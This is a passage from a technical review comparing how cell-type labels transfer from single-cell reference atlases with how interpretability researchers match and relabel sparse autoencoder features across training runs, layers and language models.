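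*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* offers the start of a list of effects. Its classes include features that track a token's position, features that promote words with particular letters, and features that regulate how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. The list covers only the minority of features that are active very often.

Other projects derive a structure from the features themselves. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) argue in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* that flat lists scatter related ideas across many features and don't show how they are connected, so they select the features relevant to one subject and arrange them in graphs. Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) groups features at several levels of detail according to their written explanations. This makes a large dictionary easier to browse,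 but features with the same vague explanation would presumably end up in the same group. Groups derived from one dictionary also have no fixed definitions that someone could apply to another dictionary.

*AlignSAE* (2025) starts from an ontology instead. After ordinary training, a second stage assigns each concept in the ontology to its own feature, which avoids shared labels for those concepts, and leaves the remaining features free. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses known concepts to guide the training of SAEs for protein models. Both methods produce new features that fit a vocabulary, so they don't help someone label an existing dictionary.

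*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that could help label features in existing dictionaries with ontology terms. It runs descriptions of the terms through a language model in several languages and averages the resulting feature activations, so that details of any one language matter less. The method is meant to match terms between ontologies, but the features that stay active for a term in every language would also be good candidates to label with that term.

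A shared vocabulary would need editors as well. The Cell Ontology took more than twenty years to reach 3,228 terms, and some dictionaries have millions of features, so a term for every feature would be impractical. A few thousand general terms, with codes to identify individual features, would be more realistic. Language models can reduce the editors' work. The Cell Ontology's editors use them to draft definitions, and an automated checker compares the drafts with the cited literature. In a pilot on 689 statements, the checker's precision and recall were both above 0.9. A human expert still reviews every change.

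### Concepts that people have no term for

The main objection to a fixed vocabulary is that a model may have learned concepts that people don't have. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) make this objection to labelling with the Gene Ontology, which they compare to searching under a streetlight because the light is there. Of the 8,000 genes in one of their models, 5,113 had no link to any biological process in the ontology, so a feature that depended on those genes could not get a suitable term.

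A vocabulary can also lack the right kind of term for a feature. An immunologist who examined one feature judged that it probably represents plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell. The ontology method labelled it "positive regulation of immune response". The method's vocabulary contained only terms for processes, so the label could not have been a cell type. Adding a vocabulary of cell types, such as the Cell Ontology, would help in that case.

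It would not help with every feature. For nearly half of the features in the study, neither the ontology method nor the immunologist, who was free to use any words, found a label. The study had only one expert and 20 features from each of two SAEs, but it suggests that a lack of terms is only part of the problem. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of the unlabelled Geneformer features in four layers tended to be active alongside labelled ones. This is weak evidence that the unlabelled features are meaningful, because the groups used in the test were so large that nearly every feature belonged to one.

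Features can still reveal gaps in human records. Silberg and colleagues used features to find at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. In those cases the vocabulary already included the right term, but nobody had applied it to the protein.

Provisional terms partly solve the problem for concepts that really are new. Brain researchers can add a cell type to the Provisional Cell Ontology without knowing its shape or function, because the definition refers to data. A feature that nobody can describe could also have a provisional term. Its record might contain a neutral name, the feature's identifier, the version of the dictionary, a set of texts that activate the feature, and a set of similar texts that don't. A judge could then try to sort new texts into the same two groups using only those examples, and the success rate would serve the same purpose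 as the F-beta score of a marker set.

If every unexplained feature got a provisional term, the vocabulary would duplicate the dictionary. The Cell Ontology's requirement for several sources suggests giving terms only to patterns that appear in several separately trained dictionaries. Many of the noisy features that Kim and colleagues found would probably fail this test. A feature that passed would have a stable place in the vocabulary, although people might still not understand what it represents.

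## Carrying labels from a reference atlas to new cells

A shared vocabulary gives annotators a list of names, but they still have to decide which name fits each new cluster. Biologists increasingly do this by comparing their cells with an atlas that experts have labelled, instead of interpreting every cluster's marker genes from scratch. This is faster and depends less on each team's judgement.

Studies differ a lot in how they label similar cells. *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease* (Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues, 2023) combined 14 datasets to build the core of the Human Lung Cell Atlas and clustered all the cells together. In 33 of the 94 clusters, the original studies' labels were more mixed than a 75/25 split between two labels.

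An atlas also helps identify rare cells. Tuft cells made up 0.01% of the lung atlas according to the original labels, so a new dataset of 10,000 cells might contain only one. A single cell can't form a cluster, but a program can still compare it with the tuft cells in the atlas.

### From the atlas to a label

Researchers first build and label the reference. Datasets from different laboratories contain batch effects, technical differences that can make cells of the same type look different. Sikkema and colleagues compared 12 methods for removing these effects and chose scANVI, a neural network that reduces a cell's activity across 2,000 genes to 30 coordinates. The network learns to place cells of the same type close together, whichever dataset they come from. Six experts then relabelled the resulting clusters, dividing 584,444 cells from 107 people into 61 types. The new label contradicted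 the original one for 31% of the cells.

Next, a program projects the new cells into the same coordinates without moving the reference cells. It finds the reference cells nearest to each new cell, 50 of them in the lung atlas, and counts their labels as votes, giving closer cells more weight. Let $w_j$ be the weight of neighbour $j$ and $y_j$ its label. If label $y$ wins, its uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j = y} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

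Here is a small vote with five neighbours, where each weight is 1 divided by the distance.

| Reference cell | Distance | Weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 T cell | 1 | 1.00 | 31% |
| CD4 T cell | 1 | 1.00 | 31% |
| CD4 T cell | 2 | 0.50 | 15% |
| CD8 T cell | 2 | 0.50 | 15% |
| Natural killer cell | 4 | 0.25 | 8% |

The three CD4 T cells account for 2.5 of the 3.25 units of weight, or 77%, so the new cell gets the label "CD4 T cell" with an uncertainty of 0.23. An analyst can set a limit and call every cell whose uncertainty is above it "unknown". Sikkema and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 in two tests and 0.2 for a later, larger version of the atlas. The cell in the example would keep its label at a limit of 0.3 but become "unknown" at 0.2.

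With weights like these, multiplying all five distances by ten would not change the result, so the uncertainty shows whether the nearest reference cells share a label, not whether they closely resemble the new cell. *Population-level integration of single-cell datasets enables multi-scale analysis across samples* describes scPoli, a method that instead measures the distance to the nearest prototype, a point that represents one labelled type. This can reveal a cell far from every known type, but there is no natural cut-off for what counts as far, and scPoli doesn't set one by default.

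Analysts can also label whole clusters this way. *Single-Cell Epigenomics Uncovers Heterochromatin Instability and Transcription Factor Dysfunction* transferred a label to a subcluster of mouse brain cells only if more than 80% of its cells mapped to that label, and named ambiguous subclusters by hand from marker genes. MapMyCells, a program used for *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, assigns labels at several levels of a taxonomy and gives confidence scores, so an analyst can keep a reliable broad label and drop an uncertain finer one.

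### Anchors, classifiers and neural networks

The Azimuth website uses anchors to compare new cells with a reference. An anchor is a pair of cells, one new and one from the reference, that are among each other's nearest neighbours. The closeness must be mutual because even a tumour cell has some nearest reference cell. That reference cell will probably have closer neighbours among the healthy new cells, so the two won't form an anchor.

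*Dopamine receptor 1-expressing cells in the ventral hippocampus encode cocaine-context associations* describes how Seurat, the software behind this method, labels new cells. The program projects the new cells onto the reference's principal components (50 in that study) and finds the anchors. It then labels each new cell by a weighted vote of nearby anchors, and the winning label's share of the vote is its prediction score. Researchers sometimes refine the labels by hand, as they did after labelling tonsil cells with Azimuth for *Continual integration of single-cell multimodal data with MIRACLE*.

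CellTypist uses a classifier. For each cell type $k$, it learns an offset $b_k$ and a weight $\beta_{kg}$ for each gene $g$ from the reference. If $x_g$ is the activity of gene $g$ in a new cell, the estimated probability that the cell belongs to type $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-b_k - \sum_g \beta_{kg}\,x_g\right)}.$$

After training, the program needs only the weights and offsets, not the reference cells. It gives each cell type its own probability, so an unfamiliar cell can have a low probability for every type. *scExtract* notes that CellTypist has no reference covering all tissues, so users must choose one that matches their sample. Researchers trained another classifier, scTab, on more than 22 million cells from many tissues. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, scTab's macro-F1 score ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across 15 organs.

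scArches, which Sikkema and colleagues used for the lung atlas, adapts a neural network that has already learned the reference. Lotfollahi, Naghipourfar and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell data to reference atlases by transfer learning*, freeze the network and add a few adjustable weights, called adaptors, for each new study. The first layer then computes

$$\max(0,\; Ax + Bs + Cs'),$$

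where $x$ is the cell's gene activity, $s$ shows which reference study a cell comes from, and $s'$ marks cells from the new study. Training changes only $C$ and a similar set of weights in the part of the network that reconstructs gene activity.

Since $s'$ is the same for every cell in the new study, the adaptors add the same amounts to all of them before the layer replaces negative values with zero. They can therefore correct a technical difference that affects the whole study, but can do little to move one cell type on its own. This helps keep unfamiliar types separate.

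In a test on 90,120 mouse cells, scArches labelled about 84% correctly from a reference with 155 cell types. Lotfollahi and colleagues had left the trachea out of the reference, and most tracheal cells received high uncertainty scores. In other tests, a cell type that made up less than about 0.5% of the data could mix with other types. They advise against using a reference built from a single study, and warn that the method is unlikely to remove batch effects stronger than those in its training data.

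### How accurate the transferred labels are

Sikkema and colleagues mapped two further datasets to the lung atlas and compared the transferred labels with those from the original studies.

| New data | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown | Correct among labelled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | 68% | 14% | 18% | 83% |
| Lung cancer samples | 77% | 1% | 22% | 99% |

The second row leaves out cancer cells and immature red blood cells, which the atlas lacks and which the method correctly marked as unknown. The healthy dataset had very fine labels, including several immune types that the atlas doesn't separate, so the table doesn't show that diseased tissue is easier to label. Some of the labels counted as incorrect for the healthy dataset may be improvements. For example, the atlas has a type for preterminal bronchiole secretory cells, which the healthy study had labelled as club or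 goblet cells.

Ergen, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus prediction of cell type labels in single-cell data with popV*, compared eight methods on the same cells. They hid the expert labels of 75,071 lung cells and used the lung cells of Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many human organs, as the reference. They translated the hidden labels into 39 Cell Ontology terms so that the two sets of labels could be compared. The methods that labelled each cell included CellTypist, scANVI and three nearest-neighbour votes with different corrections for batch effects. Their program, popV, chose the label with the most votes.

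popV produced more exact matches than any single method, but about as many completely wrong labels. Seurat's anchor method, which was not among the eight, did worse than most of them. Over all the datasets they tried, popV was about as accurate as the best single method. Its main advantage was showing which labels to trust. When all eight methods agreed, 98% of labels exactly matched the experts' labels. The figure was above 90% when at least six agreed, but below 50% when three or fewer did.

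The variety of popV's eight methods makes their agreement a better guide to accuracy. Agreement among eight versions of one standard classifier was less closely related to accuracy. Removing three of popV's methods left its accuracy about the same but made unreliable labels harder to spot.

### Matching whole clusters

FR-Match tests whether a new cluster, taken as a whole, could come from the same population as a reference cluster. Zhang and colleagues based it on the Friedman–Rafsky test, a general method for comparing two groups of points. The program first keeps only the reference's marker genes, which NS-Forest selects. It then draws 10 cells from each cluster and links all 20 into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every cell.

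Such a tree has 19 links. The program removes every link between cells from different clusters and counts the pieces that remain. If the clusters are far apart, only one link joins them, so two pieces remain. If the cells are thoroughly mixed, about ten links join cells from different clusters, and removing them leaves about 11 pieces. With $R$ for the number of pieces, the test statistic is

$$W = \frac{R - E(R)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}},$$

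where $E(R)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ are the mean and variance expected if both groups come from one population. For two groups of ten, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is slightly above 2. Seven pieces give a p-value of about 0.03, and eight give about 0.08. The program repeats this for 1,000 random draws and reports a match if the median p-value is above 0.05.

A match therefore means only that the test found no difference, and a test on so few cells can miss a small one. The result also depends on the markers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the markers for two related types of inhibitory neuron, FR-Match matched each type to both itself and the other.

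To test it with suitable markers, the researchers repeatedly split the cells of 15 brain clusters in half and matched one half to the other. Its median accuracy was about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for Seurat. This gap is larger than it looks because accuracy covers every pair of clusters. Only one pair in 15 should match, so a program that never reported a match would score 0.93.

They then removed one cluster at a time from the reference to simulate discovering a new cell type. When they removed the rosehip neurons, FR-Match correctly left the new rosehip cluster unmatched, while the other methods partly or mostly matched it to a similar cluster. The version of Seurat they tested couldn't leave a cell unassigned.

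In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues compared cells from the outermost layer of one part of the human cortex with a separate dataset of 75 clusters from all its layers. FR-Match found 13 unique two-way matches. All but one of the matched clusters in the second dataset had been found in the outermost layer. The exception was a cluster of excitatory neurons from the layer below, which the first study had probably picked up by accident. FR-Match didn't use the cells' locations, so this agreement is independent evidence that the matches are right.

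### When the reference has no suitable label

Most methods have trouble with a cell type that the reference doesn't contain. In the healthy lung test, the atlas had no separate label for regulatory T cells, natural killer T cells or several other immune types. Most of these cells were labelled as CD4 T cells, CD8 T cells or natural killer cells, often with high certainty. If all the neighbours of a regulatory T cell are CD4 T cells, the vote is unanimous and the uncertainty is 0. In this case the label is correct but too general, because most regulatory T cells are CD4 T cells.

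Agreement between methods can fail in the same way. Ergen and colleagues labelled thymus cells with a reference that lacked plasmacytoid dendritic cells. Seven of the eight methods labelled these cells as B cells or as the plasma cells that develop from them, and the eighth labelled them as dendritic cells. One of the seven, OnClass, can assign Cell Ontology terms that are missing from the reference, but it was wrong too. Two-thirds of the plasmacytoid dendritic cells had agreement scores of 5 or less. Ergen and colleagues recommend checking every score up to 6, which would catch most of the mistakes. They also advise popV users to check marker genes before trusting transferred labels. Here, high activity of CLEC4C and IL3RA showed that the cells were plasmacytoid dendritic cells.

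Transfer can also copy errors in the reference. In Tabula Sapiens, many T cells with no detected activity of the marker gene CD8A were labelled as CD8 T cells. Similar cells in the new lung data therefore received a mixture of CD4 and CD8 labels. The methods disagreed about these cells because the reference was inconsistent, and that disagreement led Ergen and colleagues to discover the mistake. If the reference had labelled all such cells as CD8 T cells, the methods might well have agreed on the wrong answer.

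A transferred label sometimes corrects an expert's mistake. popV labelled one group of thymus cells as endothelial cells, with high agreement among its methods. The original study had called these cells lymphocytes, but their marker genes supported popV's label.

### New tissues, technologies and diseases

Labeling may also fail when the reference contains the right cell type but its examples differ too much from the new cells. Differences in technology seem manageable. Sikkema and colleagues mapped 37 more datasets to the lung atlas, and 27 mapped well, including data from several sequencing methods and from isolated cell nuclei. The other ten often came from children or from studies of COVID-19, while the atlas core contains mainly healthy adult tissue.

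Differences between species can cause much more serious problems, especially for closely related types. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues, 2021) reports how well cell types could be recognised, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two distinctive types averaged 0.99 within a species and 0.88 across species. For closely related subtypes, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.50, so transferring their labels between species would be no better than guessing.

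A reference can fit new cells poorly even when few of them are labelled unknown. *ArchMap is a web-based platform for reference-based analysis of single-cell datasets* describes mapping cells from healthy people and patients with lung fibrosis to the lung atlas. 9% of the cells were labelled unknown, but only 54% had anchors in the reference. The paper suggests that the many diseased cells may explain the low number of anchors.

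High uncertainty can be informative. Sikkema and colleagues found that labels for alveolar fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, were less certain in fibrosis patients than in healthy people. The cells with the least certain labels had higher activity of genes that are barely active in healthy samples. These cells were probably still alveolar fibroblasts, and the uncertainty pointed to the effect of the disease.

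### Choosing when to write "unknown"

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 90% of labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Ergen and colleagues found that the individual methods' scores were often poorly related to accuracy. The scores were also on different scales, so popV counts each method's vote equally instead of weighting it by confidence. One cause of poor calibration, described in *scEMAIL*, is that a strong batch effect can make a classifier overconfident about a new cell type.

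Cut-offs vary too. Lotfollahi and colleagues accepted a label if it had at least half the vote. *An Integrative Strategy Delineates Modular Metabolic Remodeling and Potential Therapeutic Targets* gives 0.6 as an example of a minimum prediction score, and the minimum for the larger lung atlas was 0.8. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the programs calculate their scores differently.

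Sikkema and colleagues based the 0.8 requirement, which is the same as an uncertainty limit of 0.2, on a test with 12 labelled datasets. The requirement kept 88% of the labels that agreed with the original ones, but also 49.5% of those that didn't. At those rates, if 850 of 1,000 transferred labels were correct, 747 correct and 74 incorrect labels would remain. The error rate would fall from 15% to 9%, but 103 correct labels would be lost. The real improvement may be somewhat larger, because errors in the original labels were also counted as transfer errors.

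Many cells can also end up with the label "unknown." *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* found 53,331 cells in the larger lung atlas marked as unknown at the second level of its hierarchy. An unknown cell may belong to a new type, lie between two known types, or have poor data. As with a general ontology term, annotators should record why they used "unknown" and which labels were nearest.

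Another option is to give a broader label when methods disagree about details. *The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas* labels each cell with three methods and checks whether two of the labels share a sufficiently specific parent term in the Cell Ontology. If they do, the cell gets the parent term's name, and otherwise it is labelled "Unknown". This keeps some useful information, but it also gives one general name to cells that the methods had labelled more specifically.

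### What transfer does for shared labels

Label transfer makes names more consistent between studies. In the larger lung atlas, it identified 2,048 migratory dendritic cells in 28 datasets. Of the twelve newly mapped datasets that came with labels, only two had used that name. Researchers can now find these cells under one name, as with the aligned aliases for brain cell types.

Label transfer can't add a distinction that the reference lacks. If an atlas labels all three subtypes of proximal tubule cell "proximal tubule", the subtypes will all get that name in a new kidney dataset, even if they form separate clusters. Ergen and colleagues found an extreme case in a human brain dataset, where every neuron had the same Cell Ontology term, "neuron". They used the original study's finer labels instead, because transferring that term would have added almost no information.

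FR-Match can help find such cases. If several new clusters match one reference cluster, either the analyst has split the new cells too finely or the reference has combined distinct types. The test doesn't show which, so the analyst still has to compare the new clusters with one another.

Annotators can also treat the transferred label as a starting point and look for differences among the cells that share it. Sikkema and colleagues clustered all the atlas's monocyte-derived macrophages, a kind of immune cell, and found four main subtypes. One came mainly from fibrosis patients but also included many cells from patients with lung cancer or late-stage COVID-19. Ergen and colleagues found lung capillary cells whose markers fell between two types in the reference. These cells were already marked as intermediates in the hidden expert labels.

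New data can improve the reference. Sikkema and colleagues mapped data from a study that had used cells' positions in the tissue to identify immune-recruiting fibroblasts, a type the atlas didn't label. These fibroblasts formed a distinct cluster that also contained cells from the atlas, so annotators could give those atlas cells the more specific name. Matching cells from later studies could then get that name when they are mapped to the updated atlas.

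## Carrying feature labels from one dictionary or model to another

Interpretability researchers usually label each new dictionary from scratch, even when an older dictionary for the same model already has labels. Reusing the old labels would save most of that work, as transferring labels from an atlas does for cells. But researchers would first have to find which old feature, if any, matches each new one.

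### How to match features

Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model describe the same activation space, so researchers can compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions. Some also compare the encoder weights, which determine what activates a feature.

This doesn't work between different models, because their activation vectors can have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. Researchers instead run both models on the same texts and compare activations. If $a_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on text $t$ in one model, and $b_j(t)$ is that of feature $j$ in the other, the usual measure is their correlation,

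$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(b_j(t)-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_j(t)-\bar b_j)^2}}.$$

Either measure gives a table of similarities, but we still have to decide how to pair the features. Suppose X, Y and Z are new features, and P, Q and R are old features with labels.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
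| Z | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both X and Y with P. Greedy matching allows each feature only one partner and repeatedly picks the most similar remaining pair. It pairs X with P, then Z with R, which leaves Y with Q and gives a total similarity of 1.40. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It pairs X with Q, Y with P and Z with R, for a total of 1.95.

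The matching with the best total can still include wrong pairs. X resembles P more than Q, but the algorithm doesn't match X with P, because that would leave Y without a good match. Both one-to-one methods also match Z with an old feature, although none resembles it.

The choice of method matters less in real dictionaries than this example suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours.

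### How many features recur in a new training run

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one component of the small model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

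Many unmatched features had good labels. One feature's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.87. The algorithm paired that feature with one for short strings of characters inside longer words. Their cosine similarity was 0.10, and copying the label across would clearly have been a mistake.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each individual feature recurs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated a reappearance probability for each feature:

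$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a feature at cosine similarity} \ge 0.7}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable features tend to respond to rare surface patterns, and removing them does little harm to the model's predictions. Their labels reflect this, as 39% contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable, so a label's wording is some evidence of whether it will transfer.

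Many unstable features also seem to come from a region of activation space that every dictionary covers but divides up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in simulated data with 80 features that had independent directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature. Where it does apply, no single new feature can take the old label, though a group of features might share it.

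Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

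More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% to 29%. Even the smallest dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the labels will carry over.

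Encoder and decoder weights matched a feature to the same partner much more often, for 67% of features at 5 million tokens, but this alone is weak evidence. In one such pair, from another type of SAE, one feature was labeled as cancer and other medical topics, and its partner as mathematical expressions and code. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. The dictionaries therefore probably started from the same random weights, and runs with different starting weights might agree less.

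### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Dictionaries compared | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two for Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder agree, both at 0.7 or more | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two for Llama 3 8B | The same | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million and 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | The same | 29% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 for GPT-2 | Decoder match in at least 95% of the others | 52% |
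| Lim and colleagues | Three for Pythia-70M | Decoder match in both others | 64% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for each pair of dictionaries: the average similarity of the nearest match, the share of features with a similarity above 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion. The number of active features per token also matters. The 64% figure is for SAEs with 64 active features, and only 3% of features were stable when that number was 256.

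The studies agree on the main trends. Features recur more often when SAEs train for longer and when fewer features are active at once. Older SAE designs that use a sparsity penalty are more stable than top-$k$ designs, but they reconstruct activations less well at similar sparsity.

There is more disagreement about dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary persist in every larger one. They also compared dictionaries trained on five different collections of text. Each pair shared between 26% and 59% of its features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

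Both findings could hold if larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones that vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that dictionaries recover the most common features first, and Paulo and Belrose found that their rarest features were the least likely to be shared. But Peng and colleagues have tested the theory only on embedding models.

### Why similar directions are not enough

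Two dictionaries can contain the same directions and still activate different features on the same text. A dictionary with directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" can represent a blue square with one feature or two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a stable set of directions does not guarantee stable activations. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs give almost the same directions and activations:

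$$\lVert z(x) - \Pi z'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert W - W'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_W.$$

$z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ are the feature activations that the two SAEs compute for the same vector $x$, and $W$ and $W'$ contain the SAEs' feature directions. The $\epsilon$ terms are limits on the error. The matrix $\Pi$ puts the features in the same order and can reverse their signs.

To get closer to this, Nelson and colleagues modified a standard top-$k$ SAE by allowing negative activations, penalising overlap between directions likely to be active together, and replacing the simple encoder with one that works in several steps. With all three changes, training runs on simulated data agreed almost perfectly.

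The results on real models were mixed. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, two runs of the standard SAE shared about 23 of them. Allowing negative activations raised this to about 31, but adding the penalty lowered it to 28, and adding the new encoder lowered it to 22. The penalty helped on an image model, but the new encoder again reduced agreement. Identifiable SAEs therefore don't yet solve label transfer. With negative activations, an annotator would also have to check a matched feature's sign, since the texts that activate it positively in one run could activate it negatively in another.

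Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. Li switched off a feature in an image model, separately switched off its match from another training run, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches at random.

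A cosine similarity above 0.7 was no guarantee of passing. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs that exceeded it for both encoder and decoder weights failed. Li got better predictions from the error

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is that of the activations, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's activations divided by the first feature's. With the limit again at 0.25, this rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first test.

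A similarity of 0.7 is too low to meet the limit. In the formula, for given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. Even if two features activate in perfect proportion ($\rho = 1$), the error is at least 0.51 when their directions have a similarity of 0.7. Meeting the limit requires a similarity of at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87.

### Matching across layers

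Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector that it passes to the next layer, so researchers can often compare directions between neighbouring layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features with a match in the next layer are stable.

Earlier results from matching features across layers of the Gemma 2 models warrant more caution. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so features in different layers may match partly because they started out alike.

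Even when features in two layers are correctly matched, parts of one feature's label may not apply to the other. For example, a feature near the output may promote "are" and "were" when its match in an earlier layer does not.

### Matching across models

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 2B as a "Concept Atlas" for other models, which then don't need SAEs of their own. They ran 500,000 texts through Gemma and each new model, recorded each unit's strongest activation on each text, and looked for the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations.

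The alignment was tested by translating 100 atlas features into each new model and checking whether the results still ranked the right texts highest. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 for the main models tested, far above the 0.046 expected by chance. Even so, a label transferred this way would often describe the wrong texts.

Another test looks much more impressive, but it used only 454 Llama neurons, which the researchers had selected for their reliable descriptions. Given texts about the concept that one of these neurons represents, the method nearly always ranked that neuron first, scoring 0.97 out of 1. The stated chance score, 0.015, is for random ranking of those 454. Picking the right neuron out of the whole layer, which has more than 12,000, would be harder.

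An informal experiment labeled 45 features of Qwen 2.5 7B using an explainer for Gemma 3 27B, a language model trained to turn Gemma's activations into text. The experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's, then gave the explainer the mapped directions of Qwen's features. On average, its description of a feature was closer to the one from Qwen's own explainer than to that explainer's descriptions of other features. But it described a feature for preparing food as one for preparing mushrooms, and someone without the original label would have had no reason to doubt this.

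Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models from the start. A crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from all the models, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions of feature $i$ in models A and B, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 or 1 for one that belongs to a single model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a ratio of this kind to follow features through a model's training.

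The ratio can overstate or understate how much two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two independently trained models and found no clear division between shared and exclusive features. The paper suggests that standard training overestimates what very different models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a remedy that reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features, which leaves the rest freer to specialise. *ChronoLens* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a shared concept looks exclusive because training has split it among several features. It accepts the division between shared and exclusive features only if the crosscoder finds at least twice as many exclusive features as a control.

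In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four small language models from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of features. In the usual training setup, all four models jointly determine the active features half the time, and one randomly chosen model determines them the other half. This lets researchers use the dictionary with only one model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. Its features' activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of features trained separately and matched afterwards.

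Ognev and colleagues also tested whether labels transfer between models. They wrote one label per feature and scored it in four models for clarity, which reflects how well a label identifies what the feature responds to. Only 17% of the labels scored at least 0.9 in at least one model. Those labels averaged 0.85 across all four models, but that average includes the models in which they scored at least 0.9.

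Labels carried over less well as descriptions of what features do. Scores for the same feature in different models had a correlation of 0.93 for clarity but only 0.37 for faithfulness, which tests a label against the feature's effects. A feature can respond to the same texts in two models but have different effects in each.

### Whether a reference dictionary could serve as an atlas

A reference dictionary would need features that recur, and many do. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variation as ordinary ones.

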